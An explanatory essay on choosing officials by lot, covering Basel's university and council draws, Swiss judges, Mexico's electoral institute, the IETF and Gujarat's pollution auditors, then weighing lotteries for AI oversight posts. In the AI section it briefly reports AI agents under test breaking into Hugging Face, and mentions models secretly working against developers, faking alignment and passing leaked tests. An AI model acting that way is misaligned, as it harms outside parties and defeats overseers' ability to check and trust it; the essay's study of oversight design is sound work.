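The University of Basel used a more demanding test. Most of its professors came from elsewhere in the decades after the Reformation, but local dynasties then took over. *The dispute over privileges*, part of the university's own history, counts 80 professors between 1600 and 1700, about 60% of them from fifteen Basel families. Füssel's *Präzedenzen, Promotionen und Patrone* (2010) repeats a claim that in about 1666 only one professor was not related to all the others. In 1691 the mathematician Jakob Bernoulli complained that men took chairs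 they were unfit for, because holding any chair made it easier to move to a better one.

The city first tried to make votes harder to buy. Under a law of 1688, a draw with coloured balls removed a third of the electors, and the rest chose a shortlist of three by secret vote. After each name went on the list, that candidate's relatives had to leave the room. A second draw again removed a third of the electors, and those who remained went behind a curtain one at a time and dropped a ball into one of three boxes. Votes still decided the winner unless there was a tie. Füssel thinks such procedures could do little against the power of the families.

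Under a rule from 1718, Basel filled university posts by lot. Berger and colleagues, who based their experiment with quiz winners on this rule, describe how it worked. Candidates sent proof of their qualifications to the university's governing body, which decided who was eligible. All the professors then met. If two or three candidates were eligible, the professors chose one by lot. If there were more, the professors divided themselves by lot into three groups, each group nominated one candidate by secret vote, and a final draw chose one of the three nominees.

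Suppose there are eighteen professors, the number of chairs Basel had in the middle of the century, and a family and its allies hold ten of the votes. They win every ordinary election. Under the 1718 rule they have to win in groups of six, whose membership they can't control. If both sides vote as blocs and a coin settles ties, the family's candidate gets the chair about 62% of the time. A faction with only six of the eighteen votes would never win an ordinary election against a united majority, but under the draw it gets about 18% of the chairs, which is still less than its one-third share of the votes. The rule thus stopped a majority from taking every chair, but it didn't keep any family out.

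According to the university's history, the dynasties lasted into the eighteenth century "in a diminished form". That fits the arithmetic, but other changes could also have weakened them. Füssel gives more credit to the recruitment of professors from abroad, which mostly happened in the nineteenth century.

The evidence on politics is better, because Basel used similar draws for its councils and many other posts. *Qualified lotteries can neutralize conflicts of interest in the appointment of individuals* (Doehne and Rost, 2026) uses data on 22,017 male citizens and the families they married into. As the number of citizens grew, a man's chance of getting a first political office depended more and more on his ties to the right families, whether by birth, marriage or other close connection. Under the draw, these ties no longer mattered much.

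Geweke and Rost (2025), in *Lottery-Based Elections, Power Monopolization, and Urban Development*, compared Basel with Zurich, which had similar councils but never adopted a draw. In both cities councillors usually served for life, and the remaining councillors filled most vacancies. In 1718 Basel began drawing the winner by lot from a shortlist of three, and in 1740 it extended the shortlist to six. Geweke and Rost used records of 1,202 politicians between 1666 and 1794 to measure how much more Basel changed than Zurich after the reforms. Power became more evenly spread in Basel. Merchants replaced some of the rentiers (men who lived off investments and offices), and trade, trade taxes and spending on infrastructure rose.

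With only two cities, anything else that helped Basel's merchants after 1718 could look like an effect of the draw. A council with more merchants may also have been good for trade without being more honest. Katja Rost is an author of both studies and of the experiment by Berger and colleagues. She also argues for the method in *The rationality of qualified lotteries* (Frey, Osterloh and Rost, 2023), which claims that a draw among qualified candidates can reduce bias and increase diversity. Confirmation from historians with no stake in the idea would therefore be especially useful.

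### Whether Basel got worse professors

The usual evidence that the draw deprived Basel of talent is the loss of Leonhard Euler and Daniel Bernoulli, two of the greatest scientists of the century.

Euler applied for the chair of physics at Basel in 1727, when he was nineteen. The university filled vacancies by drawing lots among chosen candidates, according to the encyclopedia entry *Euler, Leonhard*, but he seems to have lost to the professors' judgement before any draw. *Leonhard Euler, seine Heimatstadt und ihre Universität* (Gehr and Mattmüller, 2010) reports that he got only one vote, from his teacher Johann Bernoulli. Most of his many rivals were older, and some were already well known. *300 Jahre Leonhard Euler* (Bodenmann, 2007) quotes his biographer Emil Fellmann, who considers it unfair to blame Basel for not giving a chair to someone who wasn't yet twenty.

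Daniel Bernoulli, Johann's son, did lose by lot. According to *Daniel Bernoulli*, a biography on the history of mathematics website MacTutor, he applied for the chair of anatomy and botany and then for the chair of logic, and lost the draw both times. He left for Venice and later for St Petersburg. According to another MacTutor biography, he applied unsuccessfully three more times from Russia before getting the chair of anatomy and botany in 1732. If all five failed applications reached a draw among three, his bad luck was not extraordinary, since about one candidate in eight would lose five such draws in a row.

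Daniel Bernoulli went on to win the Grand Prize of the Paris Academy ten times, so Basel clearly lost out by not appointing him. But when he first applied, he had only recently finished a medical degree and hadn't yet published the work that made him famous. He also belonged to one of the dynasties that the rule was meant to restrain, and his father was already a professor. An ordinary vote might have given him a chair for his talent or for his family name. The draw gave him the same chance as the others on the shortlist, regardless of either.

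The university as a whole also did badly while the draw was in use. The University of Basel's *Endless discussions about reform* describes a century of lost importance, fewer foreign students and complaints about lazy professors. In 1724 the city's Grand Council asked the professors to explain the decline. They blamed low salaries and a lack of support from the city, though they had an interest in not blaming themselves.

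The draw can't have caused much of the decline by then. If a professor kept a chair for 25 years on average, only about four of the eighteen chairs would have changed hands since 1718. Many other universities also struggled in the eighteenth century, and Basel had new competition from advanced schools in Geneva, Zurich, Bern and Lausanne. It's harder to rule out an effect later in the century. Historians could look for one by comparing the later work of the winners and losers on each shortlist, which would show how much ability the university lost by drawing lots for the final choice.

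### Swiss federal judges

In November 2021 Swiss voters voted on whether to choose the judges of their highest court in a similar way. Parliament elects these judges to renewable six-year terms. The parties share out the seats roughly according to their strength in parliament, so a lawyer who belongs to no party has little chance of a seat. Judges also pay part of their salary to the party that nominated them. GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body, has criticised both these payments and the need for re-election.

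The proposal came from a popular initiative led by the businessman Adrian Gasser. The federal government would have appointed an expert commission, whose members would serve a single twelve-year term. It would have admitted candidates to the draw only for their professional and personal suitability, and the procedure had to give each official language fair representation on the court. The judges drawn would have kept their posts until five years after the normal retirement age, unless parliament removed them for a serious breach of duty or because they could no longer do the job.

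Supporters said that judges who depend on a party can't be fully independent of it. The government and parliament argued that a draw would reward luck instead of merit, that judges need the democratic legitimacy of an election, and that sharing seats among the parties gives the court a range of political views. Both sides could cite the case of Yves Donzallaz, a federal judge. The Swiss People's Party refused to support his re-election in 2020 because it disliked some of his rulings, but the other parties re-elected him.

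About 68% of voters rejected the proposal, and it lost in every canton. The result doesn't show how the Swiss would have voted on the draw by itself, because the initiative combined it with tenure until retirement. Tenure alone would have removed the threat that Donzallaz faced. The draw addressed a different problem, the parties' control over who becomes a judge.

Even there, much of that control would have passed to the expert commission. It would have had little influence over the result if it had admitted everyone who was competent, but it could have excluded lawyers whose views it disliked by judging them unsuitable. Suitability, especially personal suitability, is a matter of opinion. The commission's members would have owed their posts to the government instead of parliament. Their single twelve-year term was a safeguard, because nobody could have promised them reappointment in return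 for a favour.

### Mexico's shortlists

Mexico shows what can happen when people distrust those who draw up the list. Its National Electoral Institute runs elections under a council of eleven voting members, who serve for nine years. In early 2023 four seats were about to fall vacant, including the council president's.

The constitution gives the choice to the Chamber of Deputies. A technical committee of seven first examines the applicants and sends the Chamber a list of five for each vacancy. Filling a seat takes a two-thirds vote, which normally forces the largest party to make a deal with its opponents. If the parties can't agree in time, the Chamber draws a name at random from each list. If it fails to do that, the Supreme Court holds the draw.

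In 2023 the parties didn't agree, so at the end of March the Chamber drew all four names by lot, and Guadalupe Taddei became president of the institute. She had run the electoral authority in the state of Sonora, and several of her relatives had government posts under Morena, the ruling party. Bertha Alcalde, the labour minister's sister, was also among the five women on the list for president.

Even a fair draw could be controversial, because the dispute was about the lists. The leaders of the parties in the Chamber, where Morena and its allies had a majority, had named three of the committee's seven members. The national human rights commission, whose head critics considered close to the president of Mexico, had named two, and the transparency institute the other two. Opposition politicians argued that the lists favoured people sympathetic to Morena. The committee had tested and interviewed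 applicants, but the people on the lists could be qualified and still be partisan.

When a lottery draws from a short list, whoever chooses the list has a lot of influence over the result. Suppose twenty applicants are fully qualified and four of them are friends of the ruling party. A draw from all twenty picks a friend 20% of the time. If a committee first cuts the field to five and keeps all four friends, the chance rises to 80%. An audit of the five people's qualifications would not reveal the bias, because all of them are qualified.

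The draw also changes how the parties bargain. If four of the five names on every list favor the majority, that side can expect 3.2 of the four seats from a draw and has an 82% chance of at least three. If its opponents hold out for two seats in a deal, the majority does better by letting the talks fail, so a rule meant to break deadlocks can encourage them. If the lists are balanced, neither side gains on average from a draw, though a party that dislikes risk may still prefer to negotiate.

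This problem arises with any draw that begins with a test. The test keeps out the incompetent, which answers the old objection about choosing pilots by lot. But people who want to control the post can try to control the test, which may be easier than winning an election because a committee of seven is smaller than an electorate and gets less public attention. At Basel, the professors who judged the candidates belonged to the families that wanted the chairs, so the rule helped only to the extent that the families were rivals or had members who put the university first.

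### A pool that nobody picks

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) avoids much of this problem with an entry rule that takes almost no judgment to apply. The IETF is a body of engineers that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can take part, and because it has no formal membership, it has no electorate. Since the early 1990s, a nominating committee drawn mostly by lot has chosen its leaders.

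RFC 8713, a 2020 document in the IETF's numbered series, sets out the procedure. Ten voting members are drawn by lot from volunteers. Under the original rule, volunteers had to have attended three of the last five IETF meetings. A 2023 revision, RFC 9389, counts online attendance and also admits people who have recently chaired a working group or written at least two recent standards documents. A clerk can check all of this from records. The president of the Internet Society, a related non-profit organisation, appoints a non-voting chair. People who sit on the main leadership bodies can't volunteer.

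The committee then asks for nominations, collects comments from other engineers, interviews candidates and chooses among them. Another body has to confirm its choices, such as the Internet Architecture Board for members of the steering group that approves standards. Members of the committee can't be candidates for the posts it fills that year, so someone who wants a leadership post gains nothing by winning a seat.

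The IETF chooses its selectors by lot, and they then use their judgement to choose the experts. Venice chose its head of state, the doge, in a similar way. Berger and colleagues describe a process that began with a draw from the city's Grand Council, then alternated between draws and votes, and ended with a vote. In both cases the final choice depends on judgement, so the method gives up less competence than filling the post by lot would. It also makes it harder for ambitious people to know whom they need to please.

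A draw by computer raises the question of whether somebody has rigged it. RFC 3797, which Donald Eastlake wrote in 2004, gives a method that anyone can check:

1. The chair publishes a numbered list of the volunteers.
2. The chair also announces in advance which future public numbers the draw will use, such as the results of a state lottery on a given date.
3. Once the numbers are known, a program joins them into a string of text and runs it through a hash function, which scrambles any text into a very large number.
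4. The program divides this number by the number of volunteers, and the remainder gives the position of the first person selected.
5. It removes that person from the list and repeats the calculation, with a counter added to the text, until there are enough members.

Anyone with the list and the public numbers can repeat the calculation and get the same names. The chair must finalize the list before the lottery results are known. Otherwise, adding or removing one volunteer would change all the remainders, and the chair could keep changing the list until the people they wanted came up. The public numbers must also have at least as many possible outcomes as there are possible committees, which is about 17 trillion when choosing ten people from a hundred, or some committees could never be chosen.

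This makes the draw honest, but the pool of volunteers can still be lopsided. Attending several meetings around the world used to take a lot of time and money, which favoured people whose employers paid. A large company can also encourage its staff to volunteer, so no more than two of the ten voting members may have the same main employer. Without that limit, a company that supplied 30% of the volunteers would have about a 5% chance of getting a majority of six or more seats. The limit prevents this, though people from different companies may still want the same things.

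The system has worked for more than thirty years in a field where big companies have a lot of money at stake, which is at least evidence that it's practical. It's weak evidence that the lottery selects better leaders, because there is no similar organization with elected leaders to compare the IETF with. The IETF's volunteers have also spent years on technical work, either unpaid or paid by their employers, and a national electorate would contain few people like them.

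Some campaigners would go further and choose even the leaders by lot. In a talk at SCALE (2026), a conference on open-source software, speakers urged technical societies to choose their boards this way to guard against control by large corporations. Their example was the board of Democracy Without Elections, a group that campaigns for such lotteries. That board is a much easier test than the board of a technical society, because the group's members already believe in the method and no industry has much to gain from controlling the group.

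### Drawing who inspects whom

Experts who have passed ordinary screening can also be assigned to cases by lot. This does not lower their average ability, because the same people do the same work. The best evidence that random assignment can help comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported the truth could lose the client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different system for two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to it and left the rest under the old one.

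Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every reported violation was real, auditors passed nearly nine in ten of the offending plants. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit. In response, plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

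The auditors' characters can't explain the difference, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. Here, changing who depended on whom had a large effect even though the same auditors held the post.

It's less clear how much of the credit belongs to the random assignment, because the pay and the checks changed at the same time. A simple model shows how the three could work together. An auditor who gives a false report gains the plant's future business, worth *F*, and perhaps a bribe, *b*. With probability *p* somebody finds out, and the auditor loses *L*. Lying doesn't pay if

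*F* + *b* < *p* × *L*.

Random assignment with central payment makes *F* zero, because the plant no longer decides whom to hire. The plant can still offer a bribe once the auditor arrives. Repeating the measurements raises *p*, and a well-paid job that an auditor could lose raises *L*. Without these repeat measurements, *p* would be close to zero and even a small bribe could make lying worthwhile, so a draw alone might have achieved much less. Researchers would have to test the random assignment, the payment and the checks separately to find out.

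Someone still has to decide which auditors qualify for the pool, but corrupting that decision is less tempting than corrupting the choice of a shortlist of five for a single powerful post, because a plant that gets one friendly firm onto a long list will rarely be assigned that firm. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audits.

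## Could a draw fill technical AI oversight posts?

In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly once the plants they inspected no longer chose or paid them. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems choose their own inspectors and pay some of them. A lottery could take that choice away. But few people can do the work, and inspectors see closely guarded company secrets, so a draw would be much harder to use here than in pollution audits.

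### Who checks the companies

The current arrangements began with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The essay argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. In the first step of his plan, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and help to judge whether its models are aligned, meaning that they do what their developers intend. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, and Sam Altman promised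 the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic has kept more of its promise so far. In October it gave company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors have to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can insist on redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction was unjustified. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

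OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, on narrower terms. The blogger Zvi quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR examines a single training run, the largest in which OpenAI has used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. None of the four checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list.

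Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people and that no standards for such work exist yet. In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

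A second set of posts comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of it as "police yourselves". Each company agrees to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both and sees that the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or single testing method.

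OpenAI's board has had such a committee since 2024, with the power to delay a release. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* lists the committee's first four members as a professor of machine learning, the head of the website Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. In return for permission to restructure the company, OpenAI's directors also have an unusual legal duty to consider only its mission of benefiting humanity when they decide on safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026).

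Some people already have to approve a model before a company releases it. In 2023 OpenAI described a joint board with Microsoft that had to approve the deployment of any model above a certain level of capability, though the board had no say over whether to train one. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that in June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing for four kinds of risk and a government agency that could block or withdraw a model. States have focused on auditors instead. Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic backed, concerns annual audits, and California's AB 1405 concerns a public registry of AI auditors.

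| Post | What its holder must know | Access and secrecy | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluators at Anthropic | How models are trained and how tests of them fail | Close to an employee's | Can publish findings |
| OpenAI's four assessors | A specialism, such as testing for deception | Agreed material and mostly approved staff | Can publish some findings |
| External auditor under the accord | Whether a company's controls work | Left to each company | Reports to a board committee |
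| Member of a board safety committee | Enough to question experts | Internal and external reports | Can delay a release, at OpenAI |
| Official of Amodei's proposed agency | Enough to judge test results | Test results, some of them dangerous | Could block or withdraw a model |

Evaluators need the most technical skill and have the least formal power. The people who can stop a release need less technical skill, as the first members of OpenAI's committee suggest. An argument about the character of power-seekers therefore matters most for the last two posts, where a layperson would also have the least trouble doing the job.

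### How hard the work is

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even the specialists who investigated, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, struggled. They spent six days at OpenAI in total, and had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

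Anthropic's list of what an evaluator needs, as given in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), includes financial independence, enough access and the freedom to publish. It also includes the expertise to recognise when a test has failed, for instance because the model is only pretending to be aligned. A person with no training in the field could easily accept a good test result without questioning it.

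Evaluators must also be good at keeping secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff. METR's *Updates* mentions attackers who stole a key to public AI models and others who probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Sometimes evaluators must also keep test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train a model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on a test designed so that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

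### Do the wrong people apply?

No study seems to have measured honesty, dark traits or love of power among people who apply for AI oversight work. The first premise of the power-seeking argument is therefore untested in this field, and evidence from other fields is only a rough guide.

That evidence suggests the answer depends on what the post offers. An evaluator who can publish but can't give orders has little power over anybody, and could probably earn more by building AI systems. Posts like that attracted the more honest students in Denmark. A post with the power to block a product worth billions might attract a different kind of applicant, and so might one that often leads to a well-paid job at one of the companies. Nobody has filled an agency like the one Amodei proposes, so there are no applicants to study yet.

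It's easier to see how selection could go wrong after people apply. A company that chooses its own evaluator has a reason to prefer one that is lenient or wants its business. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a company should be its embedded evaluator.

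So far, though, the companies haven't picked only friendly evaluators. METR has found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and both companies let it continue. METR also has its own funding, having raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Zvi criticises OpenAI's terms but calls all four of the evaluators it chose good choices. The conditions of the work may protect a company more than its choice of evaluator does.

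To test character fairly, researchers would give the same questionnaires and dice games to applicants for evaluator jobs, people with similar skills who don't apply, and those the companies eventually accept. They would also need to ask about opinions, because people who choose to work on AI safety are probably more worried about AI than other engineers. A draw among them would keep that outlook, just as the draw for the Good Council kept its volunteers' support for redistribution.

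### A panel of the public

The best-known proposal for using lot in AI governance would have ordinary people set policy rather than fill technical posts. In 2023 Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus both urged the United States Congress to create an agency to regulate AI. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) replied that neither had mentioned the public. They proposed a global assembly, probably commissioned by the United Nations, to agree on limits for AI and a universal bill of rights. Local assemblies would then write policies for particular places. They accept that specialised agencies may also be necessary.

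The panels that have met so far were of this advisory kind, and nobody had to act on their opinions. Meta, which owns Facebook, brought together about 6,000 randomly selected users in small groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and later asked about 1,500 people in four countries how chatbots should behave. In early 2024 the Belgian government invited 60 randomly selected residents to discuss AI over three weekends. Negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the European Union's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to influence them.

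These panels provide little evidence about whether laypeople could inspect an AI company. The Good Council's members learned a lot about wealth in six weekends, but choosing a tax-free allowance is very different from detecting deceptive behavior in a model.

Chance won't supply the missing skill either. If one person in 1,000 has it, the probability that a panel of *n* includes at least one such person is

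1 − 0.999^*n*,

which is about 1.2% for a panel of 12. For an even chance of including one, the panel would need 693 members. And a single expert among 12 wouldn't necessarily help, because the others would have to recognise that this person was right.

The same arithmetic gives the best argument for a public panel. If one person in 1,000 has ties to an AI company, there is a 98.8% chance that nobody on a panel of 12 does. But many people who understand how to train a large model learned it by working for a company that trains them, so any test that selects for skill is likely to let in more people with ties.

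A panel of laypeople would also depend heavily on whoever briefed it. If the only people who could explain a training run worked for the company conducting it, even members with no ties to the industry would have to rely on that company for information.

### A draw among qualified people

One compromise is to test people first and then draw lots. In *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies*, Conti and Seele propose something similar for boards that advise companies and governments on AI ethics. They think many of these boards are a façade, and that existing remedies rely too much on experts appointed from above. Their "qualified informed lotteries" combine selection by lot with deliberation like that of citizens' assemblies. They expect this to reduce the industry's influence and make it harder to use a board for show.

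An ethics board mostly argues about principles, so its members need less technical skill than METR's staff do. But a company could still use a board chosen by lot as a façade by ignoring its advice.

For a post with real power, the important number is the proportion of the qualified pool tied to the companies through past jobs, stock, funding or hopes of being hired. The table gives the chances for three hypothetical proportions, assuming a large pool and independent draws.

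| Share of the pool with ties | Single officer has ties | Majority of a panel of seven has ties | At least one of the seven has ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% | 52% |
| 30% | 30% | 13% | 92% |
| 60% | 60% | 71% | over 99% |

A panel is much safer than a single officer if most of the pool is independent, but riskier if most of the pool has ties, because a majority of the panel will then usually have ties too. Even when independent members hold the majority, one sympathetic member could warn a company about a surprise inspection or leak the test questions. With 30% of the pool tied, a panel of seven would nearly always include at least one such member.

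The 13% is probably too low, because people can share an outlook without having financial ties. Suppose that 10% of the pool sides with the companies in half of all disputes, and 50% does in the other half, because those disputes turn on assumptions that people in the field tend to share. The average is still 30%, but the chance of a majority for the companies rises to about 25%. A larger panel would barely reduce this, since the companies would still have an even chance of a majority in the second kind of dispute.

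The pool may also be too small. Tom's Guide repeats a figure from the film *The AI Doc* that fewer than 200 people work specifically on AI safety. That figure is crude, and engineers from other fields could learn the work, but a small pool shrinks quickly. Excluding the 30% with ties would reduce 200 people to 140. If half of those can get security clearance, 70 remain, and if 30% of them agree to serve for a year, 21 are left. Placing a team of six at each of the six companies that signed the accord would require 36.

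With a pool of 21, a company could offer every candidate consulting work or a future job before the draw, and the sums available are large. According to a report that Zvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Few individuals will be offered that much, but a drawn officer who could block a release might get very tempting offers.

Short terms would limit the time for such offers, but they would also waste experience. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it got its offices there. A newcomer who needs a month to learn a company's systems would spend a quarter of a four-month term doing so, but only about 4% of a two-year term. Drawing people for longer terms and replacing a few at a time would preserve more experience, but the pool would need people willing to leave their jobs for years.

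Finally, the companies would have good reason to influence who counts as qualified, as Mexico's parties had with their shortlists. An entry rule that a clerk can check, like the IETF's, would be harder to manipulate. But in AI it's hard to write such a rule that recognises skill without relying on experience at the companies.

### Assigning auditors by lot

A regulator could let companies keep using professional evaluators but choose by lot which evaluator reviews which company, instead of drawing people for a post. Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them, which experts have identified as a weakness, according to Reuters. Assigning evaluators by lot would directly address it.

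If evaluators were also paid centrally, as in Gujarat, a lenient report would no longer bring them more work. But someone evaluating an AI company may also hope to be hired there, and a draw can't remove that hope. A waiting period before evaluators could work for the company would remove it, but would also deter some people from becoming evaluators because they want to be free to take such jobs.

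Paying evaluators centrally requires a shared fund. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who is going to pay evaluators and how they can make a living. A levy on every company that trains models above a certain size could supply the fund, and a regulator or an independent body could hand out the money and the assignments.

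The larger difficulty is that the evaluators have different specialisms. Apollo looks for deception, Goodfire studies models' internal workings, and SecureBio has expertise in pathogens. A draw among all of them would often send the wrong specialists, and a separate draw for each specialism might have only one or two organisations in it. Common standards could eventually lead to more organisations in each specialism. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and a registry such as California's could supply a public list for the draw. Organisations would have to give some proof of skill to be listed, or the draw could select one that can't do the job.

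The companies would also object that each new auditor could leak their secrets. If a regulator drew one of four organisations each year, about three of the four would have seen a given company's secrets after five years, compared with one if the company kept the same auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought tight control over what outsiders could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, and they would presumably fight such a rule.

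A draw could instead decide what inspectors look at, which would meet less resistance because the inspectors themselves would stay the same. OpenAI and METR have agreed on one training run, and OpenAI approves most of the staff whom assessors meet. Suppose 5% of a company's staff know about a safety problem that managers want to hide. If evaluators interview 30 people picked at random, the chance that at least one of them knows about it is about 79%, but it could be zero if managers pick the 30.

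Those people would still have to be willing to talk. OpenAI recently dismissed three employees who it says broke its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. CNBC quotes a post by one of the two, Mikita Balesni, saying that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Random interviews would give staff some protection, since nobody could be blamed for having been picked. But they would work properly only if the interviews were private and the company couldn't punish people for what they said.

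### Appointed experts and a drawn jury

The remaining option is to appoint experts for their skill and let a jury of ordinary people judge how they and the companies behave. An assembly could decide beforehand what risks the public will accept. Experts would investigate incidents, which takes specialised knowledge, speed and access to information that could be dangerous if it spread. Officials would deal with emergencies within limits the assembly had set, such as who may order a company to stop training a model, for how long, and what they must publish afterwards. A jury would later decide whether everybody had kept to the rules.

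Majority voting makes a group more reliable than its members only when they are each right more than half the time. Suppose that 13 jurors judge independently. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right 77% of the time. But if a technical question is misleading enough that each juror is right only 45% of the time, the majority will be right 36% of the time.

Many disputes about AI oversight are of the first kind. Altman promised evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI then offered access for six weeks or four months, with approved contacts and no internal messages. A juror can decide whether that keeps the promise without knowing how to train a model. A juror also doesn't need that knowledge to judge whether a company had a good reason to cut a passage from an evaluator's report. METR can complain publicly about a redaction at Anthropic, but it can't reveal the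 passage, so readers can't tell who is right. A few jurors could judge the dispute if they had permission to read the passage.

Jurors would need help to understand why a detail might be dangerous, and both the company and the evaluator would try to persuade them. As in an ordinary trial, the side with the better advocate might win even if it was wrong, and here one side would usually have far more money. Jurors could hear from an expert appointed by a judge, and the organisers could keep jurors' names secret until they had ruled, to make them harder to threaten or bribe. Service would also be short enough to make compulsory, so a jury would depend less on volunteers than the other three designs would.

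Juries would have weaknesses too. People who know that an accident happened tend to think somebody should have seen it coming, so a jury might punish careful experts for bad luck. Where the facts allow it, mixing in cases where nothing went wrong, without telling jurors which were which, would reduce this bias. A jury also judges after the event, so it can't undo a release that has already caused serious harm, and fear of its ruling will restrain only people who expect to be around to face it.

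A jury would not keep power-seekers out of the expert posts either, but they would have less to gain if it could dismiss officials who misused their jobs and if nobody could serve a second term. Whoever appointed the experts would still have a lot of influence. A government that wanted faster progress could, without breaking any rule, fill an agency with people who shared its view.

Redaction disputes would be a sensible place to try juries first. A wrong decision about a redaction would matter less than a wrong decision about releasing a model. A regulator could also give the same passage to several juries and a panel of experts to see how often they agreed.
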